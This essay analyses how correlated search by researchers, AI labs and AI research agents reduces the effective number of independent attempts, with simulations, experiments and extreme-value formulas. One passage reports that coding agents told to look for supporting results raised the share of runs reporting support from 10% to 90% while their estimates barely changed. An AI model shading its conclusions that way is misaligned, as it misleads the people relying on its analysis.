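Suppose one group has a 20% chance of giving up on the better option. If five such groups were independent, all five would give up only 0.03% of the time. The groups in the simulation start with the same initial evidence, so the actual benefit of having several groups is smaller. Hedden and Raghavan also point out that a few people who try the neglected option, by chance or because their preferences differ, may produce enough evidence to correct everyone else.

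Even if researchers publish their failures in detail, it could therefore still be useful for a few others to test whether those failures are real. The expected loss from repeating one experiment is small compared with the loss from abandoning a good line of research for decades.

### What copying does to the average and the record

Researchers can also copy each other's successes, which reduces the number of independent attempts but raises the average quality of attempts. *How Intermittent Breaks in Interaction Improve Collective Intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018) describes the same trade-off in problem solving. People who influence each other produce better solutions on average than people who work alone, but their best solution is worse because they explore less.

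Suppose ten people each make one independent attempt, with values drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The expected value of the best attempt is 1.54. If the other nine people copy it, the group's expected average rises from 0 to 1.54 but its record stays the same. If all ten make a second independent attempt instead, the expected average stays at 0 and the expected record rises to 1.87.

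Copying looks better if people then improve on what they have copied. Suppose each of the ten makes an independent change to the copied solution, and the effects of these changes have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3. The expected record is then 2.00, compared with 1.87 from fresh attempts. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be only 1.69. So copying raises the record more than fresh attempts do only if the copied solution leaves enough room for improvement.

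Copying can reduce the variety of solutions that a group explores. In *The Parable of the Hare and the Tortoise*, Lazer and Friedman simulated agents working on a complex problem, with the less successful imitating the more successful. When information spread quickly through the network, the group did better in the short run but worse in the long run, because everyone soon adopted the best early solution. Agents in a slower network kept exploring different solutions for longer. Brackbill's doctoral dissertation, *The Network Structure of Collective Innovation*, which is based partly on experiments, also supports the idea that networks that spread information less efficiently do better on complex problems.

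### An experiment with two lines of invention

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) tested a similar idea with people. They put students into groups of six and gave each student 72 trials to develop a virtual remedy by combining three ingredients at a time. Pacific Standard's *Is There a Downside to Human Connection?* reports that 144 students took part.

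Two of the 56 possible starting combinations unlocked a new ingredient. One began a line of invention called A, and the other began line B. Students could develop either line separately as far as its third new ingredient. To get further, they had to combine the third ingredient from A with the third from B.

In half of the groups, every student saw the remedies of all five others after each trial. The other groups were split into three pairs, and students saw only their partner's remedies, except that from the 36th trial on, individuals occasionally visited another pair.

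| Groups that found | Fully connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
| Third ingredient of line A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Third ingredient of line B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

Seven of the twelve partly connected groups found both ingredients, and none of the twelve fully connected groups did. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. All seven groups then combined the two lines.

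The students copied quickly, and in almost 70% of cases they adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery. This gave the fully connected groups an early lead, but each group soon settled on one line of remedies. They reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average, about halfway through the experiment, and then stopped improving.

The partly connected groups did better because their pairs often chose different lines. In three of the twelve groups, all three pairs chose the same line, which is the proportion one would expect if each pair had tossed a coin. In two other groups, the pairs began on different lines, but the less successful pairs learned of a better remedy through contact and switched before anyone had completed both lines. The groups therefore needed separation at first and contact only later.

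### When better connections help

Derex and Boyd designed the task so that a group had to develop both lines to get the highest scores, which favours groups that keep their options open. Mason and Watts had earlier found the opposite result, that well-connected groups were better at solving a problem with many good but imperfect solutions. Derex and Boyd attribute the difference to the design of the tasks. Mason and Watts's participants could jump to any position on a map in one move, so a group that had settled on a mediocre solution could still find a better one. In Derex and Boyd's task, students could make the later inventions only after the earlier ones, which Derex and Boyd consider closer to how technology develops.

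Derex and Boyd expect an intermediate level of connection to work best, because separation also has a drawback that their experiment left out. Students could easily learn a new combination once they saw it, but in real life a small isolated group may lose skills or take much longer to make discoveries.

Connections between researchers may help them gather facts but make their explanations more alike. In *Facts and Figuring*, Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2015) had people solve complex problems in networks of 16. In densely clustered networks, where a person's contacts are also in contact with each other, people gathered more varied information but proposed less varied theories.

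People can also combine their knowledge instead of copying finished answers. In the simulations of *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), groups in sparse networks did better when they mostly copied, and groups in highly connected networks did better when they mostly collaborated. The highly connected groups could benefit from both by collaborating first and copying later.

Bernstein and colleagues vary the timing of contact instead of the network. They find that people who see each other's solutions only occasionally get the benefits of constant influence without its harm to the quality of the best solution. This matches the pattern in Derex and Boyd's groups and in the example of ten isolated groups of scientists, who gained from isolation only once they began to share. All the experiments use artificial tasks, so they don't show how many months or years of separation would be best for a real research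 field.

### Crowding among working scientists

Research on human proteins illustrates how concentrated a field can be. Edwards and colleagues (2011) reported in *Too many roads not taken* that more than 75% of protein research still concerned the 10% of proteins that scientists knew about before they mapped the human genome. If the other 25% covered the remaining 90% of proteins, the average previously known protein received about 27 times as much research as the average newer one.

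The familiar proteins may partly deserve this attention. Scientists probably discovered some of them early because they have large and obvious effects, and Hill and Stein found that more promising proteins attract more competition. But Edwards and colleagues noted that geneticists had linked many of the neglected proteins to disease. Herding could plausibly explain why the neglect continued. A well-studied protein comes with tested methods and a known chance of producing something publishable, so the next project on it looks safer than the first project on an unfamiliar one.

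Crowding of this kind is much more common than exact duplication. Clancy's low estimate of how often researchers make the same discovery can hold even in a field where most researchers study the same few proteins, because each protein allows many different experiments. The estimate also leaves out unpublished failures. For the effective number of draws, crowding resembles a common factor more than a small pool of ideas, because researchers who study the same protein make different attempts but will all get disappointing results if the protein turns out to be unimportant.

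## How similar AI laboratories and AI research agents are

AI research may be crowded in the same way as research on human proteins. A few companies train the leading models, and these models now propose ideas, write code and analyse results. Two researchers who have never met may therefore make related attempts because they asked the same model the same question.

### How quickly rivals catch up

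The easiest thing to measure about laboratories is how long they take to match each other. Most measurements compare closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a general index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The true lags may be longer, because laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

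The lag also depends on the ability tested. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, gives longer lags for specific skills than for general ability. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers cybersecurity, and *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks, some of them private.

| Source | Ability tested | Lag of the best open models |
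|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

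Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, so the private ones are probably a better guide. The lag also changes over time. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cybersecurity through most of 2025, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* found that the general lag fell from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months with more recent models.

The closed laboratories are even closer to one another. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that in October 2026 one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored 53 on a different general index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, although Anthropic also had a model at 58. The newsletter Interconnects AI counts only four substantive providers of closed models, so even if each had its own methods, the frontier would resemble a field with four schools.

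### What a short lag can mean

A simple model shows how long the lag would be if laboratories searched independently. Suppose two laboratories make equally many independent draws, at the same pace and from the same distribution. At any moment, one of them has the better record. The number of its draws that beat the other's record is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, and each of these draws is equally likely to have come at any point in the sequence. The chance that none of them came in the first fraction t of the leader's draws is therefore

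(1 − t)/2 + ((1 − t)/2)² + ((1 − t)/2)³ + … = (1 − t)/(1 + t).

This equals 1/2 when t = 1/3. So the leader typically passed the follower's current record after a third of the draws it has made to date, whatever the tail of the distribution. If cumulative draws double every year, the typical lag is 19 months. A typical lag of 93 days would require cumulative draws to triple every 93 days.

The expected lag is longer if the follower has fewer resources. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers Minimax and Zhipu AI combined. If a follower makes a tenth as many draws as the leader, the leader typically passed the follower's record after a twelfth of its own draws, which in the same example was about 43 months ago. Yet Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was only about three and a half months behind.

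The measured lags are therefore much too short for this kind of independent search. Copying is one possible reason. Another is that a model's score is probably the sum of many small improvements rather than the result of one outstanding draw. Luck averages out over many improvements, so laboratories with similar budgets and chips could advance almost in step without learning anything from each other. Knowing that a rival has achieved a capability may also help a follower, because it gives the follower a reason to keep looking for a way to produce it, even without any information about the rival's method.

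The most direct form of copying is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that Moonshot denies that its Kimi K3 model was a distilled copy and attributes the gains to its own changes in architecture. It adds that K3.1 Pro improved further after Anthropic and others had strengthened their defences against distillation. This counts against the claim that Chinese models owe everything to distillation, but distillation may still have played a smaller role, since the defences may not block all of it and Moonshot could have used outputs collected before they were strengthened.

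*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives some support to Moonshot's account. K3.1 Pro has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training, where Moonshot says it used much more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, so a developer can improve it without a rival's outputs. But the leading laboratories share this method too.

Laboratories also use broadly similar architectures that differ in detail. The leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts transformer, which uses only some of its parameters for each piece of text. Moonshot lists its own optimizer, its own form of attention and several other changes. Whether such a variant counts as a new draw depends on how much it changes the results. Kornish and Ulrich's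 raters faced the same problem with product ideas and could not settle it.

Staff who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, and Epoch AI names talent and distillation as possible ways for companies with less computing power to compete. Counting job moves would only roughly measure how much knowledge spreads this way, because what each new employee adds may range from nothing to a decisive method.

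### Models that make the same mistakes

Agreement on wrong answers is better evidence of similarity between models than agreement on right ones, since two good models will often both be right. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error is the probability it gave minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of pairs of models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro suggests that overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and the common architecture may be causes, but cannot separate their effects with these data.

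By the formula for averages, three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. But the correlation comes partly from the questions. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and give every question a probability of 50%, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If half of the answers are yes, their errors have a correlation of 0.96, because the same outcome enters both errors. The three models' forecasts contained some information but were much less accurate than the Metaculus community's, so a shared lack of information may explain a good part of the 0.77.

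*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much such findings depend on the baseline, the amount of agreement that an analyst expects from independent models. Many analysts calculate it from each model's accuracy alone. Two independent models that are each right 70% of the time should agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 58% of questions. But if both are right 90% of the time on an easy half of the questions and 50% of the time on a hard half, their average accuracy is still 70% and they will agree on 66% of questions. An analyst using the simple baseline will mistake the extra 8 points for similarity.

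Jo and colleagues studied the answers of 72 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When they adjusted for question difficulty, the excess correlation between models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. The same happened with 451 mostly open-weight models on a harder test.

This correction can also hide real similarity. An analyst has to estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot common to all the models looks like a set of hard questions. In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues found that OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when analysed alone but correlated when analysed with other developers' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement in full.

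The right baseline for research depends on what one wants to predict. To predict whether a second model would solve problems that the first cannot, an analyst should control for problem difficulty, since shared failure on a problem that is hard for everyone is not evidence of duplication. The analyst should not control for difficulty when predicting how often a thousand attempts on a new problem will all fail, because the problem's difficulty is common to all the attempts.

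Models also tend to give the same answers when they have an incentive to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city, and rewarded them for answering differently from an unseen partner. Two people gave the same answer 4% of the time, and two copies of the same model did so 27% of the time. Random draws from 25 equally likely answers would match as often as the people did, and draws from about 4 would match as often as the models did. The models could produce many more valid answers than that, but kept giving the same few. Their answers matched less often when the researchers told them to write a long list and pick from it at random. Pairing different models also reduced matches, though people still matched less often.

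### The ideas of AI research agents

An AI research agent is a program in which a language model carries out several steps of research, such as searching for papers, proposing an idea and criticising it. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) compared these agents' ideas with human papers in 155 research areas from 12 fields. They gave the agents sets of five related papers published between 2020 and 2025 and asked for new ideas. Five agent frameworks, each run with five language models, produced 219,655 usable ideas. Tang and Yang asked for novelty in every prompt, and in one they asked for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

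Tang and Yang summarised each idea and each paper in a common format, then used a language model to turn each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between two texts is 0 if their lists point in the same direction, and it grows as their meanings diverge. They measured breadth as the average distance between two ideas in the same research area, and compared the breadth of the AI ideas with that of the starting papers. For the other measures, they compared the AI ideas with later papers that cited at least one of the starting papers.

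| | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most frequent keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas had 7.5% less breadth than the human papers, and they had less in 11 of the 12 fields. The exception was mathematics, but there too the AI ideas stayed closer to the starting papers. Across all fields, about 90% of the AI ideas introduced a method that was not in the starting papers, but only about 10% introduced a new research question.

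Mixing models added little diversity. The average distance between ideas from two different models was 0.570, which closes about a third of the gap between the AI ideas and the human papers. The average distance between ideas from two different frameworks was almost the same, at 0.572.

The difference in distance from the starting papers is harder to interpret than the difference in breadth. A human paper may cite one of the five papers only in passing and be about something else, whereas an agent has to build its idea on all five. Some of the gap between 0.322 and 0.410 may therefore come from the task the agents were given.

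The four open-weight models are also small by current standards, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The fifth model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, accounted for only 2,400 of the 232,800 runs, all based on papers from 2022. Among the open-weight models, breadth rose with size, from 0.545 for the smallest to 0.572 for the largest. Larger models may therefore have broader ideas, but GPT-5.4 had the lowest breadth of the five, at 0.518. Its ideas were better by one measure, because it was the only model whose ideas resembled papers with about as many citations as the later human work.

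More recent models seem to behave similarly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six on tasks from its own work and found that in research they reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. Epoch AI judged the quality of the work but did not compare the models' ideas with one another. Still, a model's first attempt is probably the one it produces most often, so agents that stop there will tend to duplicate each other more than agents that try other ideas.

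### Counting distinct ideas

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas and found that only about 200, or 5%, were distinct. An average distance between ideas does not show how often they repeat.

The pool formula estimates the pool size, T, from this count. Solving 200 = T(1 − e^(−4,000/T)) gives T = 200 almost exactly, because e^(−20) is negligible. According to the formula, the first 500 attempts would already have found 184 of these ideas, and the other 3,500 would have added only 16. As with the students' pools, 200 is better treated as a lower bound. The estimate also applies only to one model, one way of prompting and one definition of a repeat. Meincke and colleagues estimated a much larger pool for GPT-4, but they used a different task and a different definition of a repeat.

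Later frameworks search the literature, have one agent criticise another's ideas, or hold tournaments between ideas. In Tang and Yang's comparison, a single prompt without any of these steps had a breadth of 0.546. The best framework, which plans its ideas in stages and checks each stage, reached 0.570, closing a little less than half the gap between the single prompt and the human figure. Another framework, in which agents discuss a proposal in assigned roles, had slightly less breadth than the single prompt.

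A model can also repeat ideas when each request is personalized. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which a small Anthropic model suggested one research direction to each of 24 AI researchers, based on their biographies and publication titles. The model produced 22 distinct ideas. Both repeats were about measuring uncertainty in medical image analysis, and in each case the two researchers worked in the same area.

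Of the 24 ideas, 22 were distinct. Because 24 ideas form only 276 pairs, even two matches imply a pool of about 130 equally likely ideas, from which a thousand researchers would receive at most 130 different suggestions. The estimate is extremely uncertain, because with so few matches the pool could plausibly contain 40 ideas or more than 1,000. The suggestions would also vary more in a community that covered more than three areas of research.

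### Coding agents that choose varied methods

AI agents seem less uniform when they analyse data. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment in which 73 teams of researchers had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic, with Opus 4.7) and Codex (OpenAI, with GPT-5.5) 20 times each. In each run, the agent had to design the analysis, write the code and state a conclusion without human help or memory of earlier runs.

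The agents used a variety of methods. Claude Code estimated an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 18 for Codex and 16 for a sample of 20 human teams. None of the agents' models was identical to a human one. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Codex matched the human teams in the diversity of its methods and that Claude Code exceeded them. The agents' estimates were still mostly close to the human ones.

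This is good evidence against the idea that AI agents always converge on a single approach. It is less informative about the number of independent draws, because 53 versions of an analysis in one run share most of their choices and so are not 53 separate attempts. Codex also varied little in its choice of regression, using ordinary linear regression in 95% of runs and almost never the main alternative for yes-or-no outcomes. The task also fixed the question and the data, so it did not test the choice of questions, where Tang and Yang's agents were least original.

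A shared instruction also changed the agents' conclusions, even though their methods varied. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, the share of Claude Code's runs that reported support rose from 10% to 90%, while its estimates barely changed. If many laboratories used similar instructions, their agents could reach the same wrong conclusion with different methods.

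### Attempts to make AI ideas more varied

Terwiesch and colleagues analysed five sets of ideas from four studies, including their own set of product ideas for students. AI ideas were less diverse than human ones in all five sets, and two alternative measures gave the same result in all 32 comparisons. The size of the difference varied greatly. For unusual uses of everyday objects, the average similarity between two ideas was 0.17 for people and 0.19 for GPT-3. For business problems related to recycling and reuse, it was 0.25 for people and between 0.45 and 0.64 for GPT-4, depending on the prompt.

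These models are old, and several newer ones did better. Terwiesch and colleagues asked models released up to early 2025 for product ideas and tried several ways to make the ideas more varied. They measured diversity as the average distance between pairs of ideas in a set of 100.

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four models from different companies, pooled | 0.763 |
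| GPT-4o, with a variety of invented personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, making existing ideas bolder, twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, a separate session for each idea | 0.452 |

The pooled ideas were about as diverse as the students' ideas. This does not necessarily contradict Tang and Yang, who found little benefit from mixing models, because the best of the four models reached 0.756 alone. A user who knew which model to choose would have gained almost nothing from the other three, though one who picked at random would have gained more, because the four averaged 0.736.

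The separate sessions are the closest match to a research field in which everyone consults the same model. When GPT-4o writes a long list, its earlier ideas are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. In separate sessions it doesn't have those earlier ideas, so it keeps producing the ones it is most likely to generate. A hundred researchers who each ask for one idea may therefore get a much narrower set than one researcher who asks for a hundred.

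Asking for originality did not help by itself. When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o make ideas bolder, many of the ideas converged on the same features, such as added scents. Giving the model different starting points worked much better, but very eccentric personas led to unusual ideas that were still similar to one another.

The average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea also fell as the set of GPT-4o ideas grew, from 0.546 with 100 ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, with no sign of levelling off. The hardest student idea to match was still 0.711 from the nearest AI idea, so the same model may never produce some ideas, however many attempts it makes.

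Xu and colleagues coordinate the suggestions instead. Their system builds a detailed profile of each researcher, generates several directions that fit, and chooses one for each person, penalising any that resemble a direction already given to someone else. In a test with 95 researchers, the average similarity between a suggestion and its closest match was 0.608, down from 0.663 when the best direction was chosen for each researcher separately. The suggestions kept 99.9% of their score for fit, although that score came from a language model, not the researchers. The method also needs a central system that tracks what everyone has received, which competing laboratories are unlikely to accept.

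A narrow set of ideas may contain a better best idea than a diverse set if its ideas are of higher quality, at least when customers can recognise a good idea from its description. In Terwiesch and colleagues' first experiment, GPT-4's ideas were seven times as likely as the students' to be in the top tenth by customers' intention to buy. Students' ideas that were very different from every AI idea tended to score lower.

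### From similarity to an effective number of draws

A breadth of 0.554, against 0.599 for human papers, is compatible with almost any effective number of draws, m, so the 7.5% difference does not show that 7.5% of the draws are lost. Suppose an AI system produces a thousand ideas. If any two different ideas are on average as far apart as two human papers, the breadth falls to 0.554 when 7.5% of pairs are identical. This happens when the system draws from a pool of only about 13 equally likely ideas, which makes m about 13. The breadth could also be 0.554 if all thousand ideas were different and each pair were slightly closer together than two human papers. In that case, m would be 1,000 if the ideas' values were independent.

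Counts of distinct ideas are more useful, but like the ratings of the students' ideas, they compare descriptions, not results. Two proposals that look unrelated may still depend on the same false assumption. The correlation of forecasting errors is based on results, but it describes typical errors, while the best of many attempts depends on the tail of the distribution.

To estimate m, an analyst would need a score for every attempt, including the failures, and a record of who or what made it. AI agents could in principle supply this, but *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) found that, of 24 automated research systems, 83% had their code released and only 38% had the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run released.

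With such data, one could calculate m directly from its definition. Suppose agents make 20 attempts on each of many problems, and 10% of all attempts succeed. If the attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on 88% of problems. If agents solve only 40% of the problems, then m = ln 0.6 / ln 0.9, or about 4.8 independent attempts instead of 20.

Some of this loss would come from differences in difficulty, as Jo and colleagues' work suggests. To find out how much a different laboratory adds, an analyst could take the problems that laboratory A failed to solve in 20 attempts and randomly split them in half. A would then try each problem in one half another 20 times, and laboratory B would try each problem in the other half 20 times. If A solved 5% of its half and B solved 15%, B's attempts would add more than further attempts by A. The two laboratories would need similar overall success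 rates, since otherwise B might solve more simply because it is better overall.

Studying rare breakthroughs would require much more data. Among 100,000 attempts, only about 100 exceed the one-in-a-thousand level, and they may fall into far fewer clusters. But agents are much easier to study this way than human researchers, because an agent can restart the same problem thousands of times, with or without access to the others' findings.

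## How much improvement correlated search leaves undiscovered

If the best result of a thousand correlated researchers is only as good as the best of a hundred independent draws, they have left better results for other people to find. To measure how much they have left, suppose that a newcomer makes one attempt independent of the others, and that every attempt has the same marginal distribution. Copying and crowding can both make the distributions differ, but starting with the same distribution for every attempt isolates the effect of dependence.

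### The newcomer's chance

If m independent draws set the current record, the newcomer beats it with probability 1/(m + 1), as *Extremes and Records* (2019) shows for any continuous distribution. With n = 1,000 researchers and θ = 0.1, the effective number m is 100, so the newcomer's chance is 1 in 101. If the researchers were independent, it would be 1 in 1,001. Correlation therefore makes success about ten times as likely here, and about 1/θ times as likely in general.

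The head count gives the right chance that one more researcher of the existing kind will have the best result. If all n + 1 researchers are related to each other in the same way and ties are impossible, each is equally likely to have the best result, however strong the correlation, so the new recruit's chance is 1/(n + 1). A recruit can have a better chance than this only by being different from the existing researchers.

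These chances are averages over many fields. In any one field, the newcomer's chance depends on how lucky the earlier researchers were. For large m, it is 1/m times the exponentially distributed random factor in Jones's result. With m = 100, the chance is above 2.3% in a tenth of fields and below about 0.1% in another tenth. One newcomer's success or failure is therefore very weak evidence of how correlated a field is.

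### The size of the improvement

How far a successful newcomer beats the record depends on the mean excess, the average amount by which draws above a level exceed it. Ghosh and Resnick (2009), in *A Discussion on Mean Excess Plots*, give a formula that covers all three kinds of tail. For a large class of distributions, the amounts by which draws exceed a high level approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale β and a shape ξ. The shape is negative for a bounded tail, zero for an exponential one, and 1/α for a Pareto tail with exponent α. If ξ is below 1, the mean excess at a level u is

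(β + ξu)/(1 − ξ).

On average, one draw in m exceeds the level u = β(m^ξ − 1)/ξ. Substituting this level into the formula gives a mean excess of βm^ξ/(1 − ξ). Reducing the effective number of draws from n to θn therefore multiplies the size of a typical improvement by θ^ξ. The chance of an improvement rises by a factor of about 1/θ, so the newcomer's expected gain, counting failure as zero, changes by a factor of about θ^(ξ − 1).

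| Marginal distribution | Average improvement if the newcomer succeeds, m = 1,000 | The same, m = 100 | Increase in expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.0010 | 0.0098 | About 97 times |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 | About 12 times |
| Exponential, mean s | s | s | About 10 times |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 28 | 8.9 | About 3.2 times |

Correlation lowers the record, so improvements are more likely. Their average size depends on the tail. With an exponential tail, it doesn't change. With a bounded or Gaussian tail, improvements are larger, because the mean excess falls as the record rises. With a Pareto tail, they are smaller, because the average improvement is proportional to the record. For α = 2, a newcomer who beats the record does so by an average of 20 if the record is 20, and 60 if it is 60.

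Some thin tails also behave more like the Pareto in this respect. Majumdar and colleagues consider tails that fall like e^(−x^δ), all of which lead to the Gumbel type. As the number of draws grows, the spread of the record increases if δ is below 1 and shrinks if δ is above 1, and the mean excess does the same. With δ = 1/2, the mean excess rises from 11.2 at the one-in-a-hundred level to 15.8 at the one-in-a-thousand level. Knowing that a record follows the Gumbel type is therefore not enough to tell whether correlation makes improvements larger or smaller.

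An analyst can estimate the direction by plotting, for many levels, the average amount by which the observations above each level exceed it. According to *Consistency bands for the mean excess function* (2015), a rising plot indicates a heavy tail and a falling plot a light one. Ghosh and Resnick warn that the method fails if α is 1 or less, because the mean is then infinite and the plot approaches a random curve. They prove their results for independent data but expect them to hold for some dependent data too.

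The expected gain rises for every tail with a finite mean. The newcomer carries the record past a level x if the old record M is at most x and the newcomer's own draw is above x. Adding up over all levels gives

expected gain = ∫ P(M ≤ x) × (1 − F(x)) dx.

Dependence does not affect the second factor, because the marginal distribution is fixed. If dependence makes the record more likely to stay below any given level, it raises the first factor at every level, so the integral rises. Slepian's inequality guarantees this condition for positively correlated Gaussian results. The condition can fail in unusual cases, such as the earlier example of two researchers who often fail together but never both score 10. Apart from such cases, correlation reliably makes improvements easier to find, but only sometimes makes each one larger.

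### When many newcomers arrive at once

Now suppose that k independent newcomers arrive together. The record becomes the best of m + k draws, so with an exponential tail its expected rise is

s × (1/(m + 1) + 1/(m + 2) + … + 1/(m + k)) ≈ s ln(1 + k/m).

A thousand newcomers raise the record by about 0.69s if it was set by 1,000 effective draws, and by about 4.6s if it was set by only 10.

| Marginal distribution | Rise from 1,000 newcomers, m = 1,000 | The same, m = 10 |
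|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | 0.0005 | 0.090 |
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.19 | 1.71 |
| Exponential, mean s | 0.69s | 4.6s |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 23 | 51 |

In the Pareto case, each improvement is smaller at m = 10 than at m = 1,000, but there are so many more improvements that the rise is larger. If the newcomers report their results one by one, they break the record 4.6 times on average when m = 10 and 0.69 times when m = 1,000, whatever the distribution.

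The larger rise only partly makes up for a worse start. With an exponential tail, the field that began with 10 effective draws ends at about 7.5s, while the one that began with 1,000 ends at about 8.2s. About half of the 4.6s rise comes from the first 90 newcomers. The full rise also requires the newcomers to be independent of one another. If they have an extremal index of 0.1 among themselves, they add only 100 effective draws and the rise shrinks to about 2.4s.

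A contest in computational biology resembles such a burst. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School and colleagues ran a two-week online contest, for people outside academia and biomedicine, to find better algorithms for labelling the genetic recombination in human immune cells. *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems* reports that participants made over 600 submissions containing 89 new computational approaches, and that 30 submissions beat the benchmark set by the US National Institutes of Health. *Changing the rules of the game* adds that some entries ran more than 1,000 times faster than existing techniques, and some came close to the highest accuracy theoretically possible on the test data. The most dramatic gains were in speed, which makes sense because speed, unlike accuracy, has no obvious ceiling.

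If each submission had been an independent draw from the same distribution as earlier attempts, 30 successes in 600 would suggest that the benchmark was only as good as the best of about 19 draws. But the 600 submissions used only 89 approaches, so they were clearly not independent. The contestants may also have been better programmers than the biologists, and so have drawn from a better distribution. The contest is good evidence that outsiders can find large improvements quickly, but it doesn't show how much of this came from their independence rather than their skill.

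### What happens as the field grows

The shortfall is how far the record lies below that of an equal number of independent draws. How it changes over time depends on the form of dependence. With an exponential tail, the shortfall is about s ln(n/m). The table compares a field with θ = 0.1, one with a shared factor for which m is exactly √n, and one with a common pool of 2,115 equally likely ideas.

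| Draws to date | Shortfall, θ = 0.1 | Shortfall, shared factor | Shortfall, limited pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.3s | 3.4s | 0.2s |
| 10,000 | 2.3s | 4.6s | 1.6s |
| 1,000,000 | 2.3s | 6.9s | 6.2s |

A constant θ reduces the improvement found by a fixed amount and leaves its growth rate unchanged. The shared factor halves the gain from each doubling of the number of draws, from 0.69s to about 0.35s, so the shortfall keeps growing. The limited pool has almost no effect at first, but progress stops once researchers have found nearly all of its ideas.

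Researchers in the field may not notice the difference by looking at how often they break records. After 10,000 draws, the chances that the next attempt beats the record are as follows.

| Form of dependence | Independent newcomer | One more insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,001 | 1 in 10,001 |
| Copying, θ = 0.1 | 1 in 1,001 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| Shared factor, m = √n | 1 in 101 | 1 in 10,001 |
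| Pool of 2,115 ideas | 1 in 2,097 | About 1 in 237,000 |

In the copying case, the next insider tries a new idea one time in ten, and a new idea beats the record one time in 1,001, so the insider's chance of setting a record is about the same as in an independent field. Records become noticeably rarer only when the pool is exhausted, and insiders could then easily conclude, wrongly, that the problem itself has no better solutions.

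Teams of AI agents show a similar range of behaviour. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, fit an effective team size of

N/(1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

to teams of up to 30 agents, where c and β here describe how similar the agents' answers are. The effective size grows in proportion to N if β is at least 1, grows more slowly if β is between 0 and 1, and levels off at 1/c if β is 0. On difficult arithmetic word problems, 30 agents that saw each other's answers gave a variety of answers equivalent to about 1.8 agents. When agents reconsidered only their own answers, the figure was about 6, although some of the extra variety consisted of different wrong answers.

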